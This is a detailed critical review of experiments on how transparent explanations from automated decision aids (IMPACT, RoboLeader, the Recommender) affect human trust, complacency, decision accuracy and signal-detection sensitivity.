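The forced choice between two plans also limits what can be inferred from the responses. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, notes that participants could not change a plan or reject both. Someone who disliked both plans might have chosen plan A only because plan B looked worse. The agent also produced plan B, so participants who chose it rejected the agent's ranking but still used one of its plans. A "correct rejection" in this task is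 therefore a much weaker rejection of the agent than taking over from it would be.

### What happened to trust

Mercado and colleagues measured trust with a Jian checklist they had modified so that participants rated the agent separately on different parts of its job. They analysed two subscales, which covered how well the agent analysed information and how well it suggested or made decisions. They compared only the ratings participants gave after their first block of missions, before anyone had used a second display.

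Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ significantly between displays. According to Bhaskara, the researchers had expected this because the information behind the explanations was always accurate. Trust in the agent's decisions was significantly higher with the most detailed display than with the least detailed, but the display with reasons alone did not differ significantly from either. The paper's abstract reports only that trust increased with transparency.

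Adding reasons therefore improved decisions by about 11 points without a detectable change in trust. Adding uncertainty to the reasons mostly helped people reject bad plans, and the group that saw both gave the agent's decisions the highest ratings. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that people can trust an agent more while rejecting more of its bad recommendations because an agent that reveals its uncertainty can earn trust in its ability to recognize its own limits. This explanation is plausible, but neither subscale measures that kind of trust directly.

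### The follow-up experiment

The first experiment had combined uncertainty with the agent's other projections, so it was unclear which had helped. A follow-up separated them. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) presented its redesigned display in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, and Chen and colleagues later described the experiment in a paper for NATO. Each of the 53 students completed 24 missions with three displays. The most basic display now included the agent's reasons (SAT 1+2), the next added projections (SAT 1+2+3), and the last added uncertainty (SAT 1+2+3+U). Because every display gave reasons, the follow-up could not repeat the comparison between displays with and without them, which had accounted for most of the first experiment's gain in correct acceptance.

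Participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice significantly more often with the fullest display than with the barest. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in rejecting wrong advice, which fits the earlier result. But participants took longer to decide with the fullest display, whereas decision times in the first experiment had not changed significantly. The researchers attribute the delay to extra reading, so the longer times are weak evidence of lower trust.

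On the two trust subscales, as Chan summarises the results, participants trusted the agent's analysis most when the display included uncertainty, but trusted its decisions most when the display had projections and no uncertainty. They also rated the display with projections and no uncertainty the most usable. They rated the display with uncertainty the least usable, even though they made their best decisions with it.

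Descriptions of these trust results vary. Chan writes that trust rose with transparency on both subscales, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* mentions only the rise in trust in the agent's analysis, and Barnes and colleagues write that trust did not improve significantly when the display showed uncertainty. These statements may be compatible if they refer to different comparisons. The fullest display could have produced more trust than the barest one without producing significantly more than the one in between. But readers who saw only one of these summaries could reach opposite conclusions about whether showing uncertainty builds trust, depending on which one they read.

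### Critical and complimentary agents

A third experiment varied the agent's tone as well as its transparency. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) compared an agent that used critical wording with one that used complimentary wording. They concluded that critical wording improved people's opinion of the agent and their trust in it at every level of transparency, and that wording mattered most when transparency was low. This may be because a display with few explanations gives people little besides tone to judge the agent by.

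Chen and colleagues also covered this experiment in their paper for NATO, where they reported data from 26 people. The measures differed on what greater transparency did:

| Measure | Result as transparency rose |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the agent's recommendations | Fell for the critical agent |
| First trust survey | No significant effect |
| Second trust survey | Trust rose |
| Self-reported reliance | Rose sharply |

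Researchers could report that transparency reduced reliance, increased it, raised trust or had no effect on trust, depending on which row they chose. This is partly because "reliance" can mean either agreement or self-reported reliance, which are different things. Self-reported reliance is how much participants said, on a questionnaire, that they depended on the agent.

Suppose a participant reads the agent's explanation closely, notices that it conflicts with a message from the commander, and chooses plan B. This counts as disagreement, but the participant might truthfully report relying on the agent "a great deal", because they could not have made the decision without its explanation. A more transparent display gives people more information to use this way, so self-reported reliance can rise while agreement falls. Chen and colleagues draw a helpful distinction between consulting an agent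 and adopting its suggestion.

Self-reported reliance can therefore reflect use that agreement does not measure. But it depends on memory and on how participants interpret the question. Someone who has spent several minutes reading explanations may report relying on them even if the explanations had little effect on the choice. It is also a questionnaire answer, like a trust rating, so liking the display can raise both. Self-reported reliance is better evidence of how people think they used the agent than of how they acted on its advice.

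The fall in agreement is also ambiguous, because participants may have rejected more of the wrong recommendations or more of the right ones. It does not necessarily mean that they trusted the critical agent less, since participants in the first experiment rejected more bad plans while rating the agent's decisions more highly.

The two trust surveys may have given different results because their questions covered different beliefs about the agent, as the weak relationship between the Jian checklist and Chancey's scale would suggest. But the surveys may not have disagreed at all, since two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects to show that the surveys disagreed.

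With 26 participants, chance could plausibly explain the results. Even if everyone had used every display, a simple comparison of two displays would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least a little over half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The first survey's result is therefore weak evidence that transparency left trust unchanged. Testing several measures also makes false positives more likely. If transparency affected none of four independent measures, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The sharp rise in self-reported reliance is harder to dismiss than the fall in agreement, which appeared with only one of the two agents. Both results should be tested in a larger experiment before designers act on them.

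### Did transparency improve trust calibration?

The researchers often described their results as improved calibration. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), an overview of IMPACT and the robotic pack mule project, concluded that participants calibrated their trust "more appropriately" as transparency increased. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) reported better "performance and trust calibration", but also longer response times, with more transparent displays.

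*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* explains that trust in the first experiment was "best calibrated" when participants most often followed right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. That is a definition of decision accuracy, so the paper's statements that performance was highest and trust was best calibrated with the fullest display describe the same result.

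The IMPACT experiments could not show whether calibration in Lee and See's sense improved. Plan A was right 62.5% of the time with every display, so the researchers could not check whether people trusted a better agent more and a worse one less. They also had no rule for matching questionnaire answers to reliability. When trust in the agent's decisions rose in the first experiment, it may have moved closer to the level its reliability justified or gone past it.

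The best argument for the researchers' wording is that trust can change from one mission to the next. An operator might trust plan A when its reasoning fits the commander's message and distrust it when the two conflict. If operators' choices followed these changes, better-calibrated trust would increase both correct acceptance and correct rejection, as in the first experiment. An average rating at the end of a block could easily hide these changes.

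But the same pattern would appear if participants became better at comparing plans. A participant could read the agent's explanation and choose the better plan while holding the same moderate opinion of the agent throughout. The researchers collected trust ratings after blocks of missions, so they could not tell these two possibilities apart. The follow-up makes it harder to treat accuracy as a substitute for calibrated trust, because participants decided most accurately with the display that included uncertainty but trusted the agent's decisions most with a display that left it out.

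A direct test would keep the three displays and vary the agent's accuracy, with plan A right in four of eight missions for some participants and seven of eight for others. If transparency improves calibration, the gap in trust between the two groups should be wider with the fuller displays. Asking for a trust rating before each choice would also show whether people trusted the right plans more than the wrong ones.

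## The RoboLeader convoy experiments: decision time and complacency

RoboLeader is a software agent that the US Army Research Laboratory developed to manage a team of robots for a human supervisor. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that used RoboLeader to study complacency, the tendency to stop scrutinising automation and let its mistakes through. The IMPACT researchers counted how often people accepted bad advice, but this measure cannot distinguish people who accepted the advice without scrutiny from those who thought carefully and still got it wrong. Wright and colleagues tried to tell the difference by also looking at how long people took to decide when the agent was wrong.

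### The convoy task

Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone) as it moved through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog. A commander sent messages confirming a hazard or reporting that it had cleared. When the convoy approached a hazard, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds.

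Over three half-hour missions, each participant received 18 suggestions, of which 12 were right and 6 were wrong. Participants always had enough information to choose the correct route without RoboLeader's help.

Each experiment had 60 participants, with 20 using each of three displays. One display showed only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. Another added the reason, such as "dense fog". The third also gave the age, in hours, of the report behind the recommendation. Wright and colleagues explained what this number meant but not how to use it. A four-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the number differently.

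In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the detour, and the two displays that gave reasons listed every hazard on both routes and whether RoboLeader had given it a high, medium or low weight.

### Complacency as a count of wrong acceptances

Wright and colleagues measured complacency as the number of incorrect suggestions a participant accepted (misuse). They treated rejecting correct suggestions (disuse) as a possible sign of distrust. The table gives the averages and trust survey scores for each group of 20 participants.

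| Display | Misuse (out of 6) | Disuse (out of 12) | Correct decisions (out of 18) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** no reasons | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 | 58.55 |
| Reasons | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 | 54.40 |
| Reasons and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 | 61.60 |
| **Experiment 2:** no reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 | 50.95 |
| Reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 | 51.75 |
| Reasons and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 | 52.00 |

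In the first experiment, giving reasons cut misuse by almost two-thirds (p = .001). Disuse hardly changed, so participants had not become more likely to reject suggestions in general. The reason only named a hazard already on the map, but seeing the hazard named beside the suggestion may have helped participants connect it with the commander's messages.

Adding the age of the report brought back much of the misuse (p = .016). Wright and colleagues suggest that participants had too much information and that the age was ambiguous. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because one extra number takes little time to read. Six of the 12 participants who made all 18 decisions correctly were in the group that saw the age, so some people either used it sensibly or ignored it. Information about uncertainty did help people reject bad plans in the IMPACT experiments, where the displays stated which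 factors were uncertain. Testing another group taught how to use the age of a report would have shown whether ambiguity was the problem.

Participants also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Of the 20 who saw no reasons in the first experiment, six accepted every wrong suggestion and two accepted none, so the average of 3.25 reflects a mixture of habits more than the behavior of a typical participant.

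In the second experiment, misuse was low with all three displays and did not differ significantly between them. Wright and colleagues conclude that access to reasoning had little effect on complacency when people knew about both routes. Misuse was also much lower than in the first experiment, so there was less of it for access to reasoning to prevent.

Despite the low misuse, participants in the second experiment made slightly fewer correct decisions overall than those in the first, because they refused about three or four of the 12 right suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment. When given no reasons, participants in both experiments made between four and five mistakes on average, mostly misuse in the first experiment and mostly disuse in the second.

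Wright and colleagues think the map caused the change. In the second experiment, it showed two pieces of information about the detour and one about the original route, which gave people more reasons to refuse the detour. They therefore call the low misuse "not particularly informative on its own". As in the IMPACT experiments, a count of one kind of error is hard to interpret without a count of the other.

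### Trust scores and errors

After the last mission, participants completed a survey with 12 trust statements that closely resemble the Jian checklist. The researchers reversed the scores for the distrust statements and added up all 12. They had predicted that reasons would raise trust and that the age of the report would lower it.

The averages in the first experiment showed the opposite pattern. Trust was lowest with reasons alone and highest when the display also gave the report's age, a significant difference (p = .029). Trust did not differ significantly between no reasons and reasons alone, and the overall effect of the display was not significant either. Wright and colleagues nevertheless write that access to reasoning reduced ratings of both trust and usability. The evidence is stronger for usability, which fell from 46.75 to 40.75 on a scale from 8 to 56 (p = .004).

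Even the usability result is hard to separate from reliance. Two of the eight usability statements were "I made use of RoboLeader's recommendations" and "I relied heavily on the RoboLeader for the task". A participant who rejected more bad suggestions could truthfully rate both statements lower, and so appear to find the display less usable.

In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group with the least misuse also reported the least trust, but misuse was highest without reasons, while trust was highest with the fullest display. The first IMPACT experiment found nearly the reverse, as the display that produced the best decisions also produced the most trust in the agent's decisions. In the second RoboLeader experiment, neither trust nor errors differed significantly between displays.

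Trust was lower in the second experiment than in the first, and the difference was significant for the groups with no reasons (p = .035) and with the fullest display (p = .006). People in the second experiment also accepted fewer suggestions, about nine or ten out of 18 based on the averages in the table, compared with 12 to 14 in the first. Across the six groups, trust was more closely related to the number of suggestions accepted than to the number of correct decisions. People may have trusted RoboLeader more when they found less to object to, whether or not they had missed something.

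Six averages can't show whether the individuals who trusted RoboLeader most also accepted the most suggestions. In the second experiment, participants completed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation meant to identify people prone to complacency. High scorers rejected fewer wrong suggestions than low scorers (p = .008), as expected, but they also rejected more right ones (p = .010) and rated RoboLeader lower on the combined usability and trust survey (p = .007). This suggests that higher trust does not always go with careless acceptance, although the group with the least misuse in the first experiment also reported the least trust. In the first experiment, the scale predicted neither correct rejections nor survey ratings.

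### What a decision time can mean

Wright and colleagues expected fuller displays to lengthen decisions, because participants would have more to think about. They therefore treated an unexpectedly short decision time as a possible sign of complacency. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the opposite inference for reactions to events, where researchers take a slow response as a sign of trust.

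Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge an alert, and the simulation then paused until they chose a route. Wright and colleagues define decision time as the time from the alert to the choice, so it could include both a delay in noticing the alert and time spent deciding. A participant who notices the alert after six seconds and accepts the detour one second later has the same seven-second decision time as one who notices it after one second and thinks for six, but only the second has given the suggestion much thought. An earlier paper on the first experiment, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), describes the time as starting when the participant acknowledged the alert, which would leave out the delay in noticing it. The definition matters because being slow to notice an alert suggests complacency, while deliberating for a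 long time suggests the opposite.

A fast decision is ambiguous even when the timing is clear. One person may accept a detour without reading anything. Another may refuse at once because a clear display lets them quickly see "dense fog" and remember the commander's message that the fog has lifted. In a later experiment with the Recommender, people also decided faster with a more transparent display but did not report more trust.

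Extra reading can also lengthen decisions, as in the IMPACT follow-up. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, its announcement was equally uninformative in both experiments, but participants took an average of 7.6 seconds to respond to wrong suggestions in the first and 11.1 seconds in the second (p = .002). The most obvious explanation is the extra information on the second experiment's map. Trust was also lower in that experiment, so a researcher who had only the times and the trust scores could easily attribute the slower responses to distrust instead of extra reading.

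### Splitting times by outcome

Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by separating decision times by whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it. A fast correct rejection, for example, cannot be blind acceptance. The table shows average times for wrong suggestions. The last column gives the number of people who accepted at least one wrong suggestion, because only they could contribute to the misuse average.

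| Display | Correct rejection (seconds) | Misuse (seconds) | People with any misuse (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** no reasons | 7.5 | 8.0 | 18 |
| Reasons | 7.5 | 6.1 | 11 |
| Reasons and age of report | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14 |
| **Experiment 2:** no reasons | 10.8 | 12.2 | 11 |
| Reasons | 11.3 | 14.4 | 12 |
| Reasons and age of report | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12 |

In the first experiment, the average response time to wrong suggestions barely differed between displays. Among acceptances alone, however, participants who saw reasons responded faster than those who saw none (p = .032). Participants who saw reasons accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, which suggests the least complacency, but they accepted them fastest, which Wright and colleagues say could indicate less deliberation.

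The conflict may come from comparing different kinds of mistake. Among people who are given no reasons, some may accept bad advice quickly because they are careless, and others slowly because they are puzzled. Reasons would help the puzzled people, leaving fewer slow mistakes but the same quick ones. The average time for misuse would then fall even though nobody had become more careless. This is plausible because the number of people with any misuse fell from 18 to 11, but the averages cannot confirm it.

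In the second experiment, participants who saw reasons took about three seconds longer over misuse than over correct rejections. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that the mistakes were errors of judgement, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .146). With the fullest display the two times were almost equal, which they interpret as possible complacency. That comparison uses an average of 12.4 seconds for misuse, but they also report an average of 15.7 seconds, again for 12 people. The times behind the higher average vary more than twice as much, presumably because they include a few very slow decisions. By the same reasoning, the higher average would suggest that these mistakes were errors of judgement too.

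Decision times for correct suggestions are also hard to interpret. In the first experiment, participants who saw reasons took longer to refuse correct advice than to accept it (p = .024), but the other two groups showed no significant difference. Wright and colleagues suggest that people with reasons were more critical and engaged. But only seven people without reasons and six with the fullest display refused any correct advice, which is too few to show that those groups were less engaged. In the second experiment, where disuse was more common, people without reasons also took significantly longer to refuse correct advice than to accept it.

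Splitting the responses also leaves less data in each category. Each participant received only six wrong suggestions, so one person's average time for misuse might come from a single decision. The increase from 7.6 to 11.1 seconds between experiments was significant for all responses to wrong suggestions combined, but not for correct rejections or misuse separately. Wright and colleagues infer from the separate results that more information on the map did not by itself lengthen decisions. The combined result contradicts this inference, and the separate results more likely lacked significance because the samples were smaller.

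Researchers could usefully compare how long the same person took to accept right and wrong advice. Somebody who accepts everything without looking should take about the same time over both. Wright and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it would not be conclusive, because a person who studied both suggestions carefully and missed the mistake could also take equally long over each. To tell these two kinds of people apart, researchers need to know what information each person used.

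### Eye tracking

Both experiments included eye tracking, which the main report used to measure mental workload. Wright and colleagues recorded pupil diameter and the number and length of fixations, the moments when the eyes settle on one point. Larger pupils tend to indicate more mental effort. Long fixations are harder to interpret, since they can mean deep concentration or daydreaming.

In the first experiment, with complete recordings from 12 people per group, none of the eye measures differed significantly between displays. In the second, pupils were larger without reasons than with them (p = .045), which suggests that reasons made the task less demanding, although the overall effect of the display was not significant. These measures are not direct evidence about trust, and the researchers averaged them over whole missions, so they do not show whether someone looked at the commander's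 message before accepting a detour.

In a separate analysis, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) combined the performance data with records of where people looked on the screen when they had limited information about the route. They wanted to know whether people accepted wrong advice through complacency or because they had trouble processing the information. They concluded that participants were probably complacent when they saw no reasons for the advice, and more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information when they had the fullest display.

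The group with no reasons and the group with the fullest display had similarly high rates of misuse, but overtrust is a plausible explanation only for the first. Someone who tries to make sense of the evidence, fails and follows RoboLeader's suggestion may not have much confidence in it. Eye movements cannot show what either group believed, because a person may ignore the commander's message out of trust in RoboLeader or because they are busy with the camera feeds. Nor do they show whether a person understood what they looked at. Later experiments with drone swarms used records of operators' checks as more direct evidence of what they consulted before deciding.

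## The Recommender experiments: telling right advice from wrong, and leaning towards agreement

In the first IMPACT experiment, each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, and in the RoboLeader experiments each saw six. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, who ran the Recommender study described in the first section, gave each participant 25 wrong recommendations per display. With that many, they could separately score how well each person told right advice from wrong and how strongly each leaned towards accepting whatever the Recommender proposed. An agreement rate mixes these two measures together.

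### How the Recommender goes wrong

Lower numbers are always better in this task, because they mean a quicker arrival, less chance of discovery or less fuel. The weights determine how hard a mission is. If arrival time counts for 80%, a participant can compare arrival times and ignore the rest, but if arrival time and discoverability count for 45% each, they have to consider both. The map shows four conditions, such as rain, but only those on a vehicle's path change its numbers.

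The Recommender makes mistakes by leaving out a relevant condition or getting the size of its effect wrong. Suppose arrival time has most of the weight, and one vehicle needs 20 minutes and the other 24, but a storm on the first vehicle's path will add 10 minutes. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it will propose the first vehicle as Plan A. On the high-transparency display, the missing storm symbol could reveal the mistake, but the display would also label the first vehicle "better" and might outline its bar in green, which would give the operator extra reasons to accept the wrong advice.

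In one in ten of the missions where its advice was right, the Recommender made a mistake too small to change which vehicle was better. The researchers included these missions so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they spotted an error.

### Scoring sensitivity and bias

Signal detection scoring needs two numbers from each participant. H is the share of right recommendations they accept (correct acceptance, or "hits"), and F is the share of wrong recommendations they accept (misuse). The correct rejection rate is 1 − F. The two scores are:

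d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

In the model behind the formulas, a person forms an impression of how good Plan A is on each mission. The impression tends to be better when Plan A is the right choice, but it varies. The person accepts Plan A whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions formed when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off. A negative c means the person accepts on fairly weak evidence.

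Take someone who accepts 91% of right recommendations and 27% of wrong ones:

z(.91) = 1.34 and z(.27) = −0.61

d′ = 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95

c = −½ (1.34 − 0.61) = −0.36

A d′ of 0 would mean that they accepted right and wrong advice equally often, so 1.95 reflects a good deal of skill. The c is negative because they refused only 9% of right advice but accepted 27% of wrong advice. Somebody with the same d′ and no lean towards agreement would judge each kind of advice correctly about 84% of the time.

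These figures are the group averages for the high-transparency display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, but the paper gives an average d′ of 2.15 and an average c of −.39. The paper's values differ because the researchers scored each person first and then averaged the scores. The z curve gets steeper near 0% and 100%, so people with extreme rates pull the average z value further from zero. For example, if one person accepts 84% of right recommendations and another accepts 98%, their average rate is 91%, which has a z value of 1.34. Their individual z values are 0.99 and 2.05, which average 1.52.

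Rates of 1 and 0 also cause a problem, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The researchers therefore treated a participant who accepted all 75 right recommendations as having accepted 74.5, and one who accepted none of the 25 wrong ones as having accepted 0.5. This correction is standard, but it has side effects when right advice is three times as common as wrong advice. A participant who made no mistakes would get a c of about −.21, which looks like a lean towards agreement. One who accepted everything would get a d′ of about .42 despite showing no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Readers should therefore look at the acceptance and rejection rates as well as the two scores.

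### What the fuller display changed

The table gives the 2024 study's averages for the two displays, both of which every participant used.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | .86 | .91 | Significant rise |
| Correct rejection | .72 | .73 | Not significant |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | Significant rise |
| Response bias (c) | −.25 | −.39 | Significantly stronger lean towards agreement |
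| Time for correct decisions (seconds) | 11.67 | 10.68 | Significantly faster |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 | Significant rise |

One summary table in the paper swaps the two correct acceptance rates, but the text and a more detailed table both show that the rate rose.

The share of correct decisions rose by about four percentage points, nearly all from a drop in disuse, the rejection of correct advice. Participants were no better at refusing wrong advice, even though the fuller display contained the information they needed to detect it.

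A display that raises H and leaves F unchanged produces both a higher d′ and a more negative c, so the stronger lean need not reflect a separate change in attitude. The lean does show how the benefit was split between accepting right recommendations and refusing wrong ones. Using the group averages, if d′ had risen by the same amount with no change in c, participants would have accepted about 89% of right recommendations and refused about 77% of wrong ones. They actually accepted 91% and refused 73%. Whether that lean is a mistake depends on how often Plan A is right, and some lean makes sense when it is right three times in four.

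The researchers timed only correct decisions, most of which were acceptances of right advice, so participants may have been faster because the graphs reduced the arithmetic or because they checked the advice less. Average trust ratings rose by only a fifth of a point and stayed below the midpoint of 3, even though participants accepted nine out of ten right recommendations.

The same formulas give rough scores for the first IMPACT experiment, using its group averages. With the plan alone, d′ was about 0.83 and c about −0.29. Adding reasons raised d′ to about 1.57 and left c at about −0.34. Adding projections and uncertainty raised d′ to about 2.10 and weakened the lean towards agreement, with c at about −0.17. Fuller displays improved sensitivity in both tasks, but the fullest IMPACT display mainly helped people refuse bad plans, while the Recommender's display helped them accept good ones.

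A likely reason is that the IMPACT agent's explanations were accurate and its fullest display flagged uncertainty. When the Recommender is wrong, its explanation is wrong too, and the display shows the false result with the same apparent certainty as a true one. The participant has to notice that a symbol is missing, which is harder than noticing a warning.

### Changing the lean without changing sensitivity

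About half of the participants also saw a label on each recommendation that described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that "highly" meant 90% confident and "somewhat" meant 60%, and the advice under each label was right on that percentage of missions.

When the label changed from "somewhat" to "highly", correct acceptance rose from .87 to .91 and correct rejection fell from .74 to .64. Response bias moved from −.23 to −.53, but the difference in d′ between the labels (1.87 versus 1.80) was well within chance. The label indicated how often such advice was right but didn't help participants judge a particular recommendation, so they became more willing to accept recommendations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

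The shift in c is real, because the acceptance and rejection rates both moved, but the correction for perfect scores exaggerates it. Each block had only five wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident". After the correction, a participant who made no mistakes would have had a c of about −.50 on the "highly confident" missions and about −.08 on the others, a larger gap than the researchers found. The acceptance and rejection rates are therefore better evidence of the shift than the size of the change in c.

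### Reliability and a stricter kind of correct acceptance

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) assigned 193 people to a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable, and to a medium- or high-transparency display. The medium-transparency display showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each number and its final scores. The high-transparency display also showed how the Recommender reached these results, including the conditions it had taken into account. Each person used one display for 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds per mission.

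Participants also had to judge whether the information behind the advice was accurate. They could call it accurate and choose Plan A, call it inaccurate and choose Plan B, or call it inaccurate but still choose Plan A because the error was too small to matter. A hit required both the right plan and the right judgement, so someone who correctly chose Plan A but overlooked a harmless error did not score one.

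| Measure | Medium to high transparency | 65% to 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Strict correct acceptance | .88 to .94 | .88 to .93 |
| Correct rejection | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time for correct decisions (seconds) | 18.0 to 13.5 | 17.2 to 14.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No significant change | 2.30 to 3.14 |

With only two plans, a participant can often pick the right one by luck or by always accepting Plan A. The stricter definition also requires them to judge the information, which gives some evidence that they understood why the advice was right.

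The disadvantage of the strict measure is that a missed hit no longer necessarily means disuse, because a participant may have accepted the right plan but misjudged the information. With the medium display, participants had significantly lower strict hit rates when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the high-transparency display reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency eliminated the extra disuse that unreliable automation causes. But the high-transparency display shows the working directly, so it would help people judge the information even if it had no effect on which plan they chose. The researchers found the same effects when they analysed only the 90 missions that were identical for both levels of reliability. This rules out a difference in difficulty, but not the possibility that some missed hits came from misjudged information.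 Reporting the plain acceptance rate next to the strict hit rate would have resolved this.

A mission counted as reliable only if the plan was right and all the information was accurate, so Plan A was right somewhat more often than the reliability levels of 65% and 90%. Anyone comparing these participants' trust with the quality of the advice has to decide whether to use the reliability level or the percentage of missions in which Plan A was right.

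The correct rejection rate again did not improve with transparency. Among people with the high-transparency display, it was .76 with the less reliable Recommender and .65 with the more reliable one, which suggests that they scrutinised the more reliable one less. This difference was significant (p = .02), but the test of whether the effect of reliability differed between displays was not. Each person's rate with the more reliable Recommender was also based on at most 12 wrong recommendations. With that Recommender, the rate was .67 for the medium-transparency display and .65 for the high-transparency display, so the added transparency made little difference to misuse.

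Trust ratings varied with the Recommender's performance, not with the display. Participants with the fuller display decided four and a half seconds faster and earned more strict hits than those with the medium display, but trusted the Recommender no more. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they would have missed the effects of transparency.

Transparency may still affect trust despite that result. In the 2024 experiment, trust rose slightly with the fuller display. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, again compared medium and high levels of information in different groups of people, using nearly the same task and trust scale as in 2023. This time average trust was significantly higher with the high level (2.57) than with the medium one (2.14). Reliability had a large effect on trust, whereas any effect of transparency seems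 small enough that not every experiment would detect it.

### When transparency lowered sensitivity

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues on managing several uncrewed vehicles, in which greater transparency made participants lean further towards agreement, reject less of the wrong advice and tell right advice from wrong less well. This was a worse result than in the later experiments, where transparency only failed to improve correct rejection.

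Not all reviewers have described this experiment as a failure. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found none in which transparency made decisions less accurate. They report that transparency improved decision accuracy in a study of an agent called "the Recommender", which is apparently this experiment.

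Both descriptions could be true, because accuracy and sensitivity (d′) can move in opposite directions. If an aid is right 75% of the time, and people with a basic display accept 80% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, they choose correctly on 77.5% of missions and have a d′ of 1.37. If a fuller display raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 50%, they choose correctly on 80% of missions, but their d′ falls to 1.28. Because most of the advice is right, accepting more of it raises accuracy even though people get worse at telling right advice from wrong. The two descriptions might also refer to different pairs of displays, as may have happened with the IMPACT follow-up.

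If sensitivity did fall, the display format could be responsible. The Western Australian researchers now use bar graphs and symbols. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that this is why their participants decided faster and reported less workload with more transparency. Other researchers, who mostly explained the advice in text, had found slower decisions or no reduction in workload. People given a long explanation and a deadline may stop reading and accept the plan. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared text with graphics while keeping the information the same.

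Practice may also matter. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two experiments in which participants sometimes chose how much the Recommender explained and sometimes had no choice. In the first, 73 people saw the low- and high-transparency displays in random order when they had no choice. The fuller display raised correct acceptance from .88 to .92 and moved c from −.30 to −.48, a stronger lean towards agreement, but did not significantly change d′, the measure of how well participants told right advice from wrong. This partly matches what Bhaskara and colleagues found.

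In the second experiment, 88 people used each display for a separate block of 50 missions. The fuller display gave no advantage in sensitivity (d′) in the first block, but in the last block people using it had significantly higher d′ than people using the basic one (p = .03). Participants may have needed time to learn where to look for the Recommender's mistakes. Those in the 2024 experiment had twice as many missions with each display (100).

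Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four of their own earlier experiments on the task. Across all six, transparency raised correct acceptance, d′ and trust, sped up correct decisions, and made participants lean more towards agreement. It did not improve correct rejection. The pooled result is much firmer evidence than any single experiment, but it comes from one research group and one kind of display. All four earlier experiments had found higher sensitivity, so the pooled analysis evidently left out Bhaskara's result and cannot explain it.

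Research on other tasks points in a similar direction. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Sargent and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many transparency experiments and found large gains in accuracy, moderate gains in speed and greater dependence on the automation.

In a 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, recommending a vehicle had little effect on how well people scrutinised the information they were given. The 142 participants did the same task with and without a recommendation. Those who saw additional information correctly judged whether it was accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was significant but far too small to explain a fall in sensitivity. People also chose the better vehicle more often with a recommendation (89%) than without one (85%), so removing the advice to make them think harder would have done more harm than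 good.

The most direct evidence about how closely people scrutinise an aid's advice comes from *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021). Participants could check the advice with a calculator, at a small cost to their earnings. People with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

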